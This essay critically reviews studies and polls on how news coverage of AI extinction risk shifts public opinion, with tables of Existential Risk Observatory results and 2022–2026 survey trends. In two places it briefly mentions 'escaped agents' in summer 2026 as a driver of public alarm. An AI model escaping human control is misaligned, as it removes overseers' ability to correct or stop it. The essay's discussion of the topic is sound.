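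Lennard's own examples fit poorly with the claim about politics. Opposition to data centres and classroom AI grew in the three years after the open letters of 2023, when extinction was already a familiar subject. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that much of the backlash had been about tangible costs until the week Coxon resigned. Talk of extinction evidently didn't prevent this opposition, though it might have slowed its growth. The Contrarian, which dislikes the warnings, concedes that they got more lawmakers to talk seriously about regulation.

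The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* gives a better example of what such talk can leave out, describing reporting on Lavender, an AI tool that the Israeli army used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. A law to stop machines from escaping human control would not address a tool like Lavender that is used under human control.

### Before and after one article or video

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that campaigns to make the public aware of the danger, has run simpler tests. It asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, shows them one article or video about AI, and then asks again. In the first study, Alexia Georgiadis questioned 500 Americans and Dutch people, 50 for each of ten items. On average, 40 per cent named AI for the first time or moved it up their list, though this ranged from 26 to 64 per cent depending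 on the item. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

In April 2023 the Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items, and added a question about how concerned people were. The Observatory's director, Otto Barten, had co-written one of the items, a TIME essay, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The figures are approximate.

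| Item | Named AI for the first time or ranked it higher | Rise in mean estimate of extinction (percentage points) | Rise in concern (scale of 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist on AI "going rogue" | 52% | 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Yudkowsky's TIME essay | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Barten and Yampolskiy's TIME essay | Not stated | 4 | 1.3 |
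| Fox News article on Hinton | 30% | 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News video on the White House's response | 30% | 8 | 0.7 |

The Observatory suggests that trust explains the pattern, since over 80 per cent of participants expressed some trust in the first four outlets and only about 58 per cent in Fox. It may be right, but the items also differed in speaker, length and content. The Fox video was about the White House's response, so it may have spent less time on the danger. Showing everybody the same article under different logos would separate the effect of trust from these differences. The samples are also small, and the results for The Economist and CNN are each only one person in 50 away from the halfway mark, on opposite sides.

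Neither study had a control group. People who answer the same question twice often change their answer for no particular reason, and the Observatory's measure counts every move up the list without subtracting moves down. If 40 out of 100 people ranked AI higher after a video about AI, and 10 out of 100 did so after a video about gardening, the AI video would account for only 30 of the 40.

A control group wouldn't remove demand effects, in which participants give the answer they think the researcher wants. People who have just watched a video about AI and extinction can easily guess which answer is expected when asked what might cause extinction. Even honest participants may name AI only because the video has just reminded them of it. The problem is worse when researchers ask people directly whether their views have changed. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, 79 per cent of participants said they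 were more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes of educational material.

Hoes and Gilardi's participants could also guess what the researchers expected, which may explain some of the rise in their first row. But participants who wanted to please the researchers probably had little reason to keep their ratings of immediate harms steady, so demand effects are a weaker objection to the result about distraction.

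All these studies questioned people straight away. The Observatory has assumed, from earlier research on opinion articles, that 15 to 20 per cent of readers change their minds and that about half of those changes last. In 2021 it placed articles in two Dutch newspapers with a claimed combined readership of 1.2 million. On its assumptions, the articles would have lastingly changed the minds of 90,000 to 120,000 people if everyone had read them, or 9,000 to 12,000 if one reader in ten had. Nobody knows which estimate is closer.

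Changing people's beliefs may not lead them to act, either. Trippenbach and colleagues, who think campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public, tested messages and favoured those about jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth becomes large, and can't relate stories about extinction to their own lives. Their conclusions fit Hoes and Gilardi's finding that immediate harms worry people more. They don't contradict the Observatory's results, because a video can persuade people that a danger exists without persuading them to act on it.

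### Opinion before and after the headlines

The Observatory's opening question is more useful when different people answer it in different years, because they haven't yet seen a video. In *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the Existential Risk Observatory gives the share of Americans who named AI without prompting:

| Survey | Share naming AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
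| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Summer 2026 | 34% |

The first rise followed the release of ChatGPT and the pause letter. The Observatory's follow-up study gives the growth as 178 per cent, but an increase from 6.9 to 12.3 per cent is growth of 78 per cent. Over the next year, Hinton left Google, the 22-word statement appeared and TIME ran a cover on the end of humanity, but the share rose only from 12 to 15 per cent. With about 300 people in each survey, that difference could be sampling error. The rise to 34 per cent came before Coxon resigned. The Observatory suspects that better AI systems and the summer's escaped agents, along with the coverage they received, caused that rise.

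The participants were paid volunteers on the website Prolific and not a representative sample, so the title's reference to "the US public" is too broad. The Observatory itself says the 34 per cent isn't very meaningful on its own. The trend is better evidence than the level, provided that Prolific has kept attracting similar people.

Polls from September 2026 give much higher figures because they mention the danger in the question. A poll for Politico, taken from 13 to 15 September, found that 17 per cent of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Common Dreams described all 63 per cent as afraid in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, but a person can see a moderate risk without being afraid of it.

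People still worried about AI's present harms. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival, but that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order of concerns. Common Dreams cites an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Worry about this present harm rose while extinction got far more coverage, though people's experience of data centres may explain the rise.

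Reuters and Ipsos had been asking the same question since March, so their polls offer the closest comparison from before and after Coxon's resignation. In the poll that ended on 20 September, 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll included 1,277 people, and the August poll presumably about as many, so the three-point rise is within the margin of error. The question was also about society in general, so people could have become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

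In the same poll, 69 per cent had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown, and 55 per cent thought slowing down would be good. Comparing people who followed the news with people who didn't would not show how the news affected opinion, because people already worried about AI are more likely to read about it. The escaped agents could also have alarmed the public and the editors independently.

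A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, would at least show who changed their mind. Researchers could also use a poll that was already under way when Coxon posted on the evening of 8 September. If the pollsters had called people in random order, those who answered on the 7th would differ from those who answered on the 10th mainly in the news they had seen.
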